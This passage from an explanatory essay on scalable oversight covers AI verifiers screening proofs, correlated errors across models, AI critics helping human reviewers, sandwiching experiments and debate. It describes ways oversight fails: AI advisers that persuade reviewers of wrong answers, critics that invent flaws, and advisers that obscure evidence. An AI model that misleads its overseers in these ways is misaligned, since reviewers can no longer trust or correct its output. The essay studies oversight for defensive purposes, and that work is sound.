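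The conditions were also easier than in real screening. The proofs answered textbook exercises, and the verifier could see a reference solution, which nobody has for an open problem. The figures themselves warrant some caution because the caption of their table still contains instructions for filling it in.

Requiring eight clean reviews also meant that the verifier rejected about 21 percent of all correct proofs, by these figures. Allowing one objection would have cut that to about 10 percent, while raising the share of flawed proofs among those passed from 7.5 to 11 percent. The looser rule is probably better if experts read everything that passes, since it rejects about half as many correct proofs. If nobody reads the work after it passes, the stricter rule makes more sense.

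### When a crash counts as a rejection

A screener can also reject work it failed to read. In *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026), an AI system tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes, which let people communicate over unreliable channels. The system could accept a proof only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved it. If one of them crashed or returned an unreadable answer, the system recorded that model as not approving.

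This precaution stops a proof from passing just because a checker crashed. But in 10 of the 12 checks, the Claude verifier returned either an error or nothing the system could read. The proof could not pass any of those 10 checks, and the stored results looked exactly like ordinary rejections. The system ran for 186 hours and cost $5,694 without alerting anyone to the problem.

The verifier therefore needs a third verdict, "no result", which sends the work back for another check. Fang and colleagues similarly retried any proof up to three times until all eight reviews had finished. An organizer should also slip some proofs known to be right into the queue, because a screener that rejects nearly all of them is broken.

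### Errors that several models miss

Xu and colleagues also found that a second model can be valuable. In three of the 12 checks, Gemini approved a claimed solution that GPT rejected. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have reported three solutions to the open problem. No expert judged these proofs, but Xu and colleagues still regard the problem as unsolved.

Asking the same model again helps much less. In the data from Fang and colleagues, all eight reviews caught the flaw in about 61 percent of the flawed proofs, and none caught it in about 6 percent. If the reviews were independent and equally likely to catch every flaw, each would have to miss about 71 percent of flaws for all eight to miss 6 percent. All eight would then catch the same flaw only about once in 19,000 cases. The model evidently catches most flaws nearly every time and a few almost never, so an organizer would gain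 little from a ninth review.

Different models can also have a shared blind spot. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree 82 percent of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. A fairer measure subtracts this chance agreement:

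$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two models agree 94 percent of the time, their similarity is $(0.94-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.67. They then share seven of every ten mistakes, compared with one in ten by chance. Goel and colleagues' measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

"Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight" found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models get more capable. If that continues, a second AI verifier will catch fewer of the errors the first one misses, even when it comes from another company.

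As with human reviewers, an organizer can measure how much two verifiers' misses overlap by giving both the same proofs with known flaws. If each misses 20 out of 100 flawed proofs and they share 15 of those misses, the second verifier catches only five that the first missed, and it still adds its own false rejections.

### How many rejected proofs experts should read

Even a verifier that does well in tests may reject good work from a new model or in a new field. To find out how often this happens, experts have to read a random sample of the work it rejected. If they choose which rejected proofs to read, they will probably pick the most promising ones and overestimate how many good proofs the verifier rejects.

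Suppose a verifier passes 450 of 1,000 proofs and rejects 550. Experts read the 450 and find that 48 are valid. If the rejected proofs include another six valid ones, only 1.1 percent of the rejected proofs are valid, but the verifier has rejected 6 of the 54 valid proofs, a false rejection rate of 11 percent. A small sample of the rejected proofs would probably contain none of the six.

If $K$ of $N$ rejected proofs are valid and experts read $n$ at random, the chance that they miss all of them is roughly

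$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^K$$

To show that the false rejection rate is below 10 percent, the organizer has to rule out six or more valid proofs among the 550. Experts would need to read 216 rejected proofs without finding a valid one, because with six in the pile this would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The same calculation for other limits gives:

| False rejection rate below | Rejected proofs to read, none valid | Total readings per valid result |
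|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 | 11.9 |
| 10% | 216 | 13.9 |
| 5% | 347 | 16.6 |

Screening had cut the number of expert readings per valid result from about 20 to 9.4, but showing that the false rejection rate is below 5 percent uses up most of the readings saved. The attempt would also usually fail. If the verifier had wrongly rejected only two of the valid proofs, or 4 percent, a sample of 347 would have just a 14 percent chance of containing neither.

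Starting with work that is known to be valid takes much less effort. If a verifier passes 59 valid proofs out of 59, the organizer can be 95 percent confident that it rejects fewer than 5 percent of proofs like those. The proofs have to resemble the real candidates, so official competition solutions are a poor test of how the verifier handles AI-written research. The 48 valid proofs from the example are also unsuitable, because the verifier has already passed them. The organizer should have experts read one early batch that the verifier hasn't screened and keep the valid proofs for later tests.

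Experts can also check a rejection faster than they can referee a full proof. OSVerify gives a specific error for each rejection, and the expert has to read the whole proof only if that error turns out not to be real and fatal. If each check takes half an hour, checking 216 rejections takes 108 hours, plus the time for any full readings. Because people may agree too readily with an objection they have just been shown, the organizer should put a few rejected proofs into the ordinary queue without marking them as rejected.

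Experts can use verifier scores to decide what to read first. In the data from Fang and colleagues, proofs with just one objection made up less than 14 percent of the rejected proofs but about half of the correct ones among them. Experts who read that group would recover many good proofs quickly. They should still read a random sample from the other groups, because otherwise nobody would discover a type of good proof that the verifier always rejects. When estimating the false rejection rate, they should weight each group by its size.

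Experts also need to read a random sample of the work that passes if they can't read all of it. By the same reasoning as in the first section, experts who catch 70 percent of flaws would have to read about 213 passed proofs and find no flaws to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of all passed proofs are flawed.

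## Giving expert reviewers an AI assistant

The AI verifier that screens work can also give a list of suspected errors to the expert who reviews the work that passes. The list may lead the expert to flaws that would have taken hours to find. But an expert who has seen the list no longer judges the work independently, and may accept a false objection or stop looking for errors in the parts the verifier didn't flag.

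### Model critiques of summaries and code

An early experiment at OpenAI used short texts that raters could check without special training. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write and critique summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They asked paid raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. In half the cases, the raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could edit or adopt with a click.

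Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Raters found it 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent with the model's critiques, without taking much longer. The writers also judged whether the raters' other critiques of these summaries were valid. With assistance, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. About 29 percent of assisted raters' critiques were invalid, compared with 27 percent of unassisted raters' critiques, so invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

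Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested the idea on programs. The reviewers were contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience programming in Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code. To create bugs with a known location, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers and wrote down what they had broken. They were asked to use bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.

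OpenAI trained its critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of earlier critiques. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did.

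OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT's help did better than those without it 60 percent of the time. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They were also about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own reviews and contained fewer invented bugs. The reviewers seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms, not by finding bugs the model had missed.

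McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". In 24 percent of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and because reading the critique may have persuaded some raters to see a flaw that wasn't there.

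### What scientists and programmers get from an assistant

Research papers are closer to work that no single expert can fully check. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2 percent for those of each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

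The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. They misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long supplements, or treated small issues as serious. The scientists needed an average of 9.5 minutes to judge each criticism, so an assistant that produces 40 criticisms would add more than six hours to an expert's work. The study doesn't show whether the criticisms would have helped these scientists review the papers, because they only judged the criticisms.

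Models and people may also be good at finding different problems. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and graduate-student reviews of 72 data-analysis projects. The AI often caught programming errors and invalid methods that the students overlooked, but was worse at judging what the results meant and whether the report made sense as a whole. In mathematics, Bastounis and colleagues similarly divided the work, using GPT-6 Astra to look for differences between OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs and doing the checking themselves.

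Much of the other evidence concerns what people like or accept. In a trial, the AI conference AAAI-26 added an AI review to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers, in 5,834 survey responses, preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at a software company acted on 73.8 percent of an AI reviewer's comments. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though it fell in one project. The 73.8 percent figure doesn't measure whether the comments were right, because it also counts bad advice that developers followed.

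### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy directly in the fact-checking study of 1,918 sentences described in the first section. Their AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

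The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time overall, but only 60.5 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less. A majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3 percent of those 280. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for these sentences and kept the AI's verdict for the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. They chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so it may work less well on new ones. Combining the AI with human votes also beat the AI alone at a range of other cutoffs.

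They then tested whether AI assistance could improve human accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. One group of raters worked alone, and nine groups each saw a different selection of the AI's output. Only the combination of search results and selected quotations improved accuracy significantly, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. The table shows Jain and colleagues' results separately for sentences the AI had judged correctly and those it had got wrong.

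| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| All of that, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
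| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

(The two figures for unassisted raters average to about 67 percent, not 69.3, so the exact gain from quotations is uncertain.)

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best where the AI was right, but were no more accurate overall than raters without help. Their accuracy where the AI was wrong must have fallen to roughly 40 percent to offset the gains. On the sentences the AI got wrong, accuracy fell significantly when the verdict came with a confidence score or with reasoning and evidence, but not when it was shown alone, so raters seem to have followed wrong verdicts more readily when something supported them.

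Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Using their majority vote on the 280 sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, but many of the raters had already done the task before. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the quotations no longer helped significantly. These more experienced raters were less accurate when they saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, than when they had no help. Using unassisted votes on the difficult sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3 percent, so practice probably accounts for part of the earlier 91.3 percent.

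These raters weren't experts. The later results suggest that assistance that helps beginners may be useless or harmful to more skilled people, so organizers should test it on the people who will use it.

### Why a convincing explanation can lower accuracy

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability $h$ without help, and the assistant is right with probability $a$. The assistant persuades the reviewer to adopt its verdict with probability $p$, whether or not the verdict is correct. Otherwise, the reviewer keeps their own judgment. The reviewer's accuracy is then

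$$(1-p)h + pa$$

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, and it moves closer to the assistant's accuracy as the assistant becomes more persuasive. On Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences, the AI was right about 60 percent of the time and an unassisted rater about 69 percent. If the AI persuades the rater half the time, accuracy falls to about 65 percent. On the full set, the same persuasion would raise the raters' accuracy from 75 to 81 percent, still below the AI's own accuracy of nearly 88 percent.

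For a reviewer with an assistant to do better than either would alone, the reviewer has to reject wrong advice more readily than right advice. An explanation can help if it exposes a mistake that the reviewer can recognize. But if the reviewer can't tell a sound explanation from a plausible false one, better writing makes both more persuasive.

### When the model is the stronger partner

Averages of this kind could explain the main finding of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. To compare different tasks, the paper expresses the differences as *Hedges' g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average results. A positive number means the human-AI pair did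 better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Two of the experiments show the difference. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

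The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them used models similar to current ones. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), reported an update covering 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) and worse than the better partner ($g = -0.35$), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

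The model from the previous section shows why it is hard for an expert to improve on a stronger assistant. If the expert is equally accurate whether the assistant is right or wrong, the pair beats the assistant only if

$$\frac{\text{chance of rejecting wrong advice}}{\text{chance of rejecting right advice}} > \frac{a/(1-a)}{h/(1-h)}$$

For an expert who is right 70 percent of the time alone, this gives:

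| Assistant's accuracy | How many times more often the expert must reject wrong advice than right advice |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 42 |

An expert can do better than an assistant that is right 60 percent of the time, even without telling its good advice from its bad. When the assistant is right 99 percent of the time, the expert must be 42 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, or the rejections will make the results worse.

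People can learn to tell good advice from bad, but most experiments don't give them much chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 2024 collection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical study had 30 trials in one session, and people got no practice and weren't shown the correct answers afterwards. Where people saw AI explanations but never learned the right answers, human–AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone ($g = -0.31$). Where they saw both, pairs tended to do better ($g = 0.3$), but this rests on only 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the studies deliberately varied whether people learned the answers, so other differences between the studies might also explain the result. An organizer can still try this kind of feedback cheaply by training reviewers on work with known flaws and telling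 them after each piece whether they were right to follow the assistant.

Once the model is better than experts at a type of work, giving every case to an assisted expert will probably be less accurate than using the model's verdict alone. It makes more sense to give experts the cases or parts of the job they still do better, as Jain and colleagues did. The update to the meta-analysis found better results where people and AI had separate subtasks, though again this is only a correlation. For a research report, the assistant might check the code and citations while the expert judges whether the experiments answer the question.

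An organizer may want an expert's verdict even when the model is more accurate on average. If the goal is to learn whether a model can be trusted, a verdict from that model or a closely related one is weak evidence, however good its record. The expert's verdict is useful here only to the extent that it is independent of the model's.

### How to present the help

Experts should judge the work first and see the assistant's view afterwards. For example, suppose an expert finds 70 percent of errors alone. The assistant lists 60 percent of the errors, and the expert confirms 95 percent of those. If the expert sees the list first, relaxes, and finds only 35 percent of the errors that aren't on it, the detection rate is

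$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.71$$

In that case, the assistant adds only one percentage point to the detection rate. If the same expert reads the work carefully before seeing the list, and the expert and the assistant miss errors independently, the detection rate is 87 percent.

The size of the effect is invented, but people do follow suggestions they see first. In an experiment with 410 crowd workers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels toward the AI's. Scoring the model against these assisted labels raised its F1 for some categories by as much as 0.56, compared with labels from people working alone. The tasks were subjective, so the workers had less to check than an expert reading a proof. But an organizer who measures a model with grades that the model influenced could overestimate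 it in a similar way.

Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe software that enforces this order by making reviewers finish their own evaluation before it shows the AI's beside it and highlights the differences. They didn't test whether this improves accuracy. According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), the 2025 ICLR conference similarly gave reviewers AI feedback only after they had submitted their reviews.

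Reviewers may dislike the extra step. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that in a field experiment at a Swedish company, developers generally preferred to get the AI's code review at the start rather than ask for help when they wanted it. People who have already given a verdict may also look for reasons to keep it, a form of the bias examined in *Confirmation bias* (2025). The organizer should therefore let reviewers change their verdicts without penalty, and keep both verdicts to see which changes were improvements.

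The assistant should show evidence before a verdict, or instead of one. For a disputed citation, it can display the passage from the cited paper next to the claim and let the expert compare them. A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, as one did for Jain and colleagues' raters, but a genuine quotation may still come from an unreliable source or omit a sentence that changes its meaning.

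For the same reason, each critique should point to a place the expert can check. CriticGPT attached its comments to quoted lines of code. In the study of Nature-family papers, an AI reviewer objected that a program would fail if two of its training examples were too similar. It quoted the line responsible and also reported that a test of that line had produced an error. An expert can repeat the test in minutes, then use the time saved to decide whether such examples would occur in practice.

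This rule doesn't work well for omissions, because there is no faulty passage to quote. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all deletions of information. The form should therefore let the assistant name what is missing and say where it should be. Before reading the work, the expert should also make a short list of what it must contain.

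Finally, the organizer should measure accuracy separately where the assistant is wrong, because the average can hide serious damage. Here are invented results for an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy where the assistant is right | 80% | 96% |
| Expert's accuracy where it is wrong | 70% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 79.5% | 92.7% |

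An organizer who looked only at the last row would adopt the assistant, even though experts now miss most of its mistakes. A random sample of 500 pieces would contain only 25 on which this assistant is wrong, too few for a precise estimate. It is better to deliberately collect about 100 such cases, including flaws the assistant missed and sound work it objected to. The test should also include the assistant working alone, to show whether the expert improves on it.

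### Where help stops working

An assistant is of little use if the expert can't tell real flaws from invented ones. Suppose half of the errors an assistant lists are real. If the expert confirms 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the invented ones, 90 percent of the confirmed errors will be real. If the expert accepts both kinds equally often, only half of the confirmed errors will be real, despite the expert's approval. This can happen to experienced people outside their specialty. McAleese and colleagues noticed that their contractors sometimes didn't know the Python libraries a program used.

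False objections are a bigger problem in long work, because an assistant can write in seconds an objection that takes an expert days to refute. If the objection is that a lemma on page 40 fails in dimension seven, the expert may have to work out that case from scratch. The organizer can ask the assistant for a counterexample, a failing test or a short formal proof, and set the objection aside as undetermined if the assistant can't supply one. Some real errors will then go unresolved, particularly those spread over many parts of a program or argument. McAleese and colleagues didn't test their critic on bugs of that kind, and most of their programs were short.

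The assistant may also share the errors of the model that wrote the work. If a model gets a theorem wrong when it writes a proof, it is likely to get it wrong again when it looks for mistakes. A model can also fail to explain a flaw that it is able to detect. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write summaries, to judge whether they were flawed and to describe the flaws. Its yes-or-no judgments suggested that it could recognize some flaws that its critiques did not reveal, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. An organizer can therefore ask the assistant for a numerical score as well as critiques, and have human reviewers spend longer on work that receives a poor score but no specific objection.

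Using an assistant from another company may help, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In the study of Nature-family papers, AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for human reviewers. If three assistants find nothing wrong with a chapter, they may all have missed the same error, so the expert should still read some of the passages they didn't criticize as carefully as they would without an assistant.

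## Sandwiching experiments: testing a review procedure against known answers

When two experts and an AI assistant approve a proof that nobody can check in full, there is no known answer to compare their verdict with. An organizer can test their procedure only on work whose flaws somebody already knows, which means the work can be checked. Sandwiching experiments make such work hard to check by giving it to reviewers who know too little to review it unaided.

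### Cotra's proposal

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed working on tasks where a model already knows more than most people. In one example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They may question it however they like, but they may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Clinicians grade the result at the end. The setup is called "sandwiching" because the model's knowledge falls between that of the untrained people and that of the clinicians.

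The untrained people don't know which of the model's answers are wrong, and they have to decide for themselves when they have checked enough. They stand in for future experts, who will have to supervise models that know more than they do. If the clinicians approve the result, the same method might help clinicians supervise a stronger model. If not, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because once models do work that no expert can check, nobody will be able to grade the result.

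The graders don't need more training than the reviewers if they have more information. *automation collapse*, a post about automating AI safety research, mentions a version of sandwiching in which people with extra context supply the right answers. Researchers then test whether feedback from people without that context leads a model to the same answers. An organizer could do this with a research report by showing the reviewer only the text and the grader the full record of the experiments.

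### The first experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, with existing answer keys in place of experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which has questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

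Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant and then another 100 alone.

| Share of answers that were right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
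| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model at its best, but these figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model without help, because a sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which would be impossible for work that nobody can check, though accuracy hardly rose during the session.

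The assistant made people both more accurate and more confident. When the four participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached 99 percent confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

### A good score without any checking

A person can improve on a model without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose someone knows 20 percent of the answers to a set of questions and copies the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, on the familiar questions and the unfamiliar ones alike, the person scores

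$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.80$$

The 5-point gain comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If a newer model is also right 75 percent of the time but correctly answers every question the person knows, there are no such questions, and the person scores 75 percent, the same as the model.

Bowman and colleagues' MMLU result is about what this strategy predicts. Each question had four options, so someone who scores 57.2 percent alone, guessing when they don't know, must know about 43 percent of the answers. Copying a model that is right 57.2 percent of the time on the rest gives

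$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

and the participants scored 75.4 percent. The match is partly luck, because people and the model must have known many of the same things, and good questioning could draw better answers out of the model. But the result doesn't require any skill at evaluating the model.

*Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper by Gabriel Recchia and six co-authors, found some evidence for this explanation in the original transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they didn't consult the model at all. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. People would produce this pattern if they answered what they knew and quickly deferred on the rest, but also if they talked longer about harder questions, and the transcripts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

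The QuALITY transcripts show no such pattern, and hardly anyone could have known the answers in advance. Participants asked the model to quote the story, then searched the text for the quotation. This is real checking, but it works because a quotation is a short piece of evidence that can be checked directly, and a disputed legal argument or a 300-page proof usually has no equivalent.

### Talking to the model

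The researchers then designed two experiments in which prior knowledge would help much less. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave an answer, questioned the model, and could then change their answer. Half of them first read two arguments the model had written, one for each option.

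Participants were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterwards. If they had copied the model's original answers, they would have scored 75 percent.

The extended version of *Confirmation bias* has enough detail to show how participants ended up scoring lower than the model. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants found the right answer to 72 of those. To finish at 71 percent overall, they must have failed to accept about 103 of the model's 576 right answers. So when they departed from the model, they were right only about 41 percent of the time.

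Even the 72 successes include some luck. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. The others included people who clicked the opposite of what they meant and people who learned nothing useful.

Those who read arguments for both options ended at 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the difference in improvement wasn't significant. Those who read both sides did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. That comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating, but it fits the idea that seeing both sides makes people less ready to follow the model. Offering a £6 bonus for useful questioning had no measurable effect.

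### Researching the model's answer

The second experiment tested whether people would do better with more time and independent sources. In it, 106 freelancers, who earned $17.50 per question, worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability for every option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and adjusted their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final judgment. Half of the freelancers also saw six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer.

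Participants who had suggested questions were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without them and 75 percent for GPT-4. At 20 minutes a question, the participants in both groups spent about 1,700 hours on research, and on average they did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

Many of the suggestions were poor, which is probably why they didn't help. For the 12 questions GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did significantly worse than those without. The researchers then changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each right answer. The difference disappeared in the second group, which had 39 participants, but it is unclear whether the bonus was the reason.

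When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after researching it. Many wrote that they had found no evidence against the answer and had taken this as support for it. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

This can happen because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Suppose it makes ten claims, one of them false, and the reader looks up three at random. There is a 70 percent chance that all three are true, in which case a perfectly rational reader who started out 75 percent sure of the answer would become about 81 percent sure. In the other 30 percent of cases, the reader would find the false claim and reject the answer. A rational reader's average confidence in wrong answers would therefore fall from 75 to about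 57 percent. In the experiment, average confidence rose, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

Ten other people answered the questions using only online research, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 percent, with individual scores from 50 to 90 percent. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that the same hours are better spent having people answer independently and comparing their answers with the model's. If a person who is right 73 percent of the time and a model that is right 75 percent of the time make unrelated errors, they agree on 61.5 percent of two-option questions and are right on 89 percent of those. An organizer could accept the answers they agree on and send the remaining questions to an expert.

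None of these participants were selected for expertise in the subjects, and the researchers caution that the bias may be weaker in experts or with better procedures. The experiments show that a review procedure can sound careful and still add nothing, though they don't show that assisted review fails in general.

### Deference as the score to beat

Before relying on a review procedure, an organizer should check that it scores higher than accepting every answer the model gives. On questions with two options, a reviewer's score differs from the model's only when the reviewer overrules the model. Each correct overruling gains a point and each mistaken one loses a point, so the reviewer beats the model only if more than half of the overrulings are correct.

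Suppose a model is right on 150 of 200 test questions, and reviewers overrule it 40 times, 28 of them correctly. The reviewers score 150 + 28 − 12 = 166, or 83 percent, compared with 75 percent for always deferring to the model. If overruling were no better than tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur less than 2 percent of the time. A split of 24 to 16 would also raise the score, to 79 percent, but chance would produce one at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The 160 questions on which the reviewers agreed with the model don't affect this comparison, so a test needs enough questions to produce many disagreements.

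The answers reviewers recorded before seeing the model's also show where a gain came from. If reviewers correctly overruled the model 28 times, and in 20 of those cases had already answered the question correctly and confidently, most of the gain came from knowledge that a stronger model may soon have. On the remaining questions, they corrected the model 8 times and may have changed a right answer to a wrong one as many as 12 times.

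A review procedure can be less accurate overall than deferring to the model and still be useful if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If reviewers stop 30 flawed programs and wrongly reject 45 good ones, they make more mistakes than someone who approves everything. They are still worth having if approving a flawed program does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The organizer should decide how to weigh the two mistakes before seeing the results.

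### Experiments with debate

Researchers have used similar tests to find out whether people judge better when two advisers argue opposite sides. In early experiments reported in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that written debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters were people who had read a QuALITY story, and the judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. In about half of the consultancy errors, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skillful adviser would presumably do this better.

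Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the debate nor the story. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Under consultancy, stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with the advisers more often whether or not the advisers were right.

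In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited judges who already held mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate between two AI advisers improved the judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percent compared with a single adviser, and moved some skeptics toward the accurate view.

In the experiments by Michael and Khan and their colleagues, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50 percent. This is a good test of whether judges can resist a misleading adviser, but it doesn't show that debate beats simply deferring to the model, because a model that argues for its own answer is usually right much more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* calls this second arrangement *open consultancy*, and its researchers knew of no published experiment in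 which human judges, using debate or a similar procedure with a leading model, had beaten it. When reading a new result on debate, it helps to check which kind of adviser was used for comparison.

The QuALITY debates were also easier to judge than a dispute about research. The judges lacked information, but they could understand it once they had it, and a genuine quotation could settle the argument. A judge of a 300-page proof might have the full text and still be unable to follow it. Obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can find the false step, also rarely arise when both sides can quote the story.

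### Questions that non-experts can't look up

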